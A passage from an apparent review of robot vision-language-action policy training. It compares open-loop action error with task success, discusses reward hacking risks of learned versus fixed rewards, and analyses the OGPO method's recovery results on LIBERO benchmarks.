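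Even before VLA models, researchers had reason to doubt that a policy that matches recorded actions more closely is better at the task. In 2021, Ajay Mandlekar and colleagues tested policies on robomimic, a benchmark for learning from human demonstrations, and found that the version of a policy with the lowest error on held-out recordings was often not the most successful. In 2023, Daniel Dauner and colleagues found on the driving benchmark nuPlan that the planners that best predicted a human driver's path were not the ones that drove best in simulation.

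*Let It Be Simple* (2026) compares a full VLA policy on LIBERO with a version that receives no readings of the arm's state. The two were about equally accurate on recorded demonstrations, with an error ratio between 0.93 and 1.03. In LIBERO's fixed scenes, the camera images already show most of what the missing readings would add.

The policy without the readings failed when it had to control the arm. To locate the problem, the researchers restored the simulator to moments just before or at the grasp in that policy's failed attempts. The situations were recoverable, since the full policy succeeded from these two starting points 94.4% and 91.7% of the time, compared with only 5.6% for the policy without the readings. The two policies would have scored almost equally on matching the actions in the demonstrations.

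*When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a more extreme failure on RLBench, another simulated benchmark. A fine-tuned policy had errors of only centimetres on held-out frames but never succeeded in 20 attempts per task and setting. Attempts ended within 23 steps, when the motion planner rejected a commanded position as unreachable. The policy's demonstrations were keyframes up to half a metre apart, so errors could carry the arm out of reach faster than with ordinary short steps. The researchers also considered full fine-tuning necessary but didn't have enough memory for it.

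*Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found the same gap on a real UR5 arm. OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and a simpler imitation policy made coherent single-step predictions but didn't produce stable trajectories. Predicting continuous actions instead of tokens made the motion smoother over short stretches but didn't remove the instability.

Open-loop error is still useful because it can identify a policy that has learned almost nothing, and measuring it requires no robot time. But when two policies both have small errors, the difference between those errors may not help much in predicting which policy will succeed.

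### Is a fixed comparison harder to hack?

*Towards Long-Lived Robots* argues that learned reward models are highly vulnerable to hacking because they make mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. For example, a policy judged from camera images might learn to hold the gripper between the camera and the banana so that it appears to have grasped the banana. LifeLong-RFT avoids this particular danger. Its formula compares commands with a recording that the policy can't alter, so a misleading image can't raise the score.

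A fixed formula isn't enough to prevent reward hacking, though. The drone's jerk penalty was fixed, but a drone that did nothing got the highest score. T2VLA's comparison is also fixed, but its reference can be one of the policy's own failed attempts. LifeLong-RFT prevents hacking by giving its highest score to a copy of the operator's action, which works only as well as the demonstrations do.

The same design excludes all evidence of failure, so LifeLong-RFT's score stays the same whether or not the robot lifts the banana off the table. A camera-based judge can at least lower the reward if the gripper closes beside the banana, and Robo-Dopamine's judge was usually right about real attempts.

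Training is therefore likely to go wrong differently with a flawed judge than with action matching. A flawed judge can give rising reward to a policy that keeps failing, as GPT-5 did in the SOLE-R1 experiments. With action matching, reward is more likely to keep rising after success has stopped improving. The reward curve alone won't show either problem.

*Towards Long-Lived Robots* reports no experiment that measures reward hacking under both kinds of reward, so its claim rests mainly on argument. In the VLA-RFT experiments, the world-model reward helped more than plain action distance, so the benefit of the added information outweighed any harm from the model's errors.

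### Repairing the reward and the data

One fix is to score where a chunk moves the hand as well as the commands it contains. If the commands are displacements, a program can add them up and compare the hand's final position with the operator's. This would catch a steady drift and allow different routes within the chunk, but it wouldn't show whether the banana moved with the hand. NORA-1.5's subgoal ranking goes further by predicting the resulting image, which probably helped on the real arm, but a policy could exploit errors in the predictions.

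Another repair is to tolerate small differences in timing. The reward could compare a proposed chunk with recorded chunks that start one step earlier or later and keep the best match:

$$R_{\text{shift}}(a)=\max_{s\in\{-1,0,1\}}R_{\text{traj}}\big(a,a^*_{t+s}\big),$$

where $a^*_{t+s}$ is the recorded chunk that begins $s$ steps after the current frame. A policy that repeats the whole movement one step late would then lose nothing. The motion and the gripper should shift together, because if the gripper could shift separately, releasing the banana before it reached the plate would also earn full credit.

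The deeper problem is that demonstrations rarely show recovery, which better data would address. Zhang and colleagues analyse a simple way to collect such data by adding random noise to the commands while an expert performs the task. The noise pushes the robot slightly off course, and the recording includes the expert's response. They prove that this can prevent errors from growing exponentially if the expert can recover from small disturbances. The expert doesn't have to watch the learned policy or correct its mistakes. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, enough noise worked about as well as more elaborate methods that query the expert repeatedly.

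This repair suits action matching because the reward formula can stay the same and only needs reference actions for situations slightly off the usual path. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary imitation keeps errors from compounding severely if the demonstrations cover a sufficiently spread-out set of states and the operator can stabilise the system. But a human operator is less consistent than the experts in these proofs, and adding noise near a fragile object could break the object. FlowPRO's operators correct the policy's real mistakes instead of adding random disturbances, but this requires rollouts and close supervision.

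Occasional closed-loop checks are worth running whatever the reward. In 20 attempts, the full LifeLong-RFT policy should succeed about 19 times and the version without trajectory alignment about once, so a check of this size would expose the collapse. Detecting LifeLong-RFT's 3.8-point gain over SFT would take several hundred attempts per policy. The checks can also be used to decide when to stop training, although the process then relies on reports of success even if the reward doesn't.

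### OGPO and learning to recover from recordings

OGPO, which Gao and colleagues introduce alongside their disturbance tests, is meant to teach recovery without new rollouts. It splits recordings of successful and failed attempts wherever the gripper opens or closes, since these moments often mark the end of a stage such as reaching or grasping. Each stage gets a goal and a label $y$, which is 1 if the attempt achieved the goal and 0 if it didn't. In a successful attempt, every stage is labeled 1. For failed attempts, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B labels each stage from its first, middle and last frames.

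The reward for each recorded step is

$$r_t=-0.01+R_{\text{prog}}\,(\rho_{t+1}-\rho_t)+\delta_t\big[R_{\text{success}}\,y-R_{\text{fail}}\,(1-y)\big].$$

The progress $\rho$ rises evenly from 0 to 1 during an achieved stage and stays at 0 during a failed one. The constants $R_{\text{prog}}$, $R_{\text{success}}$ and $R_{\text{fail}}$ set the sizes of the rewards and the penalty. The indicator $\delta_t$ is 1 at the last step of a stage and 0 otherwise. The small constant penalty discourages unnecessary steps.

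A value network then learns to predict the future reward from each image and instruction. The advantage $A_t$ of a recorded action is the reward over the next few steps plus the value predicted after them, minus the value predicted at the start. Training imitates each recorded action with weight

$$\omega_t=\min\big(e^{A_t},\,20\big).$$

An action with an advantage of 1 counts 2.7 times as much as one with an advantage of 0, and an action with an advantage of −1 counts 0.37 times as much. This weighted imitation makes up 60% of the training loss, and ordinary SFT on successful demonstrations makes up the rest.

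OGPO gives some recorded actions more weight than others, and failed attempts can add situations that clean demonstrations lack. But the policy still learns only from recorded actions. The weights are never negative, so training still imitates the actions that led to failure, but less strongly. Progress also rises evenly with time, so a fumble within an achieved stage earns the same reward as the useful steps around it.

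In the robustness tests, Gao and colleagues compared OGPO with SFT on all the demonstrations, using the $\pi_{0.5}$ model. The first four tests come from LIBERO-Plus and the last three from the new set of disturbances. All figures are success rates in percent.

| Change or disturbance | SFT | OGPO |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 62.8 | 61.5 |
| Starting position of the arm | 69.8 | 76.6 |
| Visual noise | 69.5 | 73.1 |
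| Object layout | 85.4 | 86.6 |
| Noise in the commands | 86.6 | 96.2 |
| Reversed gripper commands | 76.8 | 87.7 |
| Errors in the hand's movement | 86.0 | 90.1 |

The largest gains came with a reversed gripper and noisy commands, where the policy has to continue after something has gone wrong. Performance with new camera viewpoints got slightly worse, which makes sense because OGPO doesn't train the policy on them.

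On undisturbed LIBERO tasks, OGPO raised success from 77.1% to 97.1%, starting from a policy trained on only a few demonstrations. This was only 0.2 points higher than SFT on all the demonstrations, which reached 96.9%. With the $\pi_0$ model and 3,000 training steps for each method, OGPO beat SFT by 13.6 points on LIBERO-Spatial and 11.1 on LIBERO-Goal. Both OGPO results were below the published ones for fully fine-tuned $\pi_0$, so part of this advantage may be faster learning.

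It is also unclear why OGPO recovers better than the SFT baseline. OGPO trains on failed attempts, while the baseline learns from successful demonstrations. Running SFT on the same recordings, including the stages completed in failed attempts, would show how much the data contributed. Removing the weighted imitation lowered success in the ablation, which suggests that the weighting matters, but that test used undisturbed tasks.

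OGPO took about 68 hours on four RTX 4090 GPUs for all four LIBERO suites, while GRPO in a simulator took about 175 hours on eight A100s for one suite. But OGPO needs more than LifeLong-RFT does, because a person or policy has to produce failed attempts, someone has to report which attempts failed, and a vision-language model has to judge their individual stages. Gao and colleagues tested OGPO only in simulation and acknowledge that dividing attempts by gripper movements may not suit tasks whose progress doesn't depend on those movements. Wiping a table, for example, might produce one long stage in which every stroke earned the same reward.
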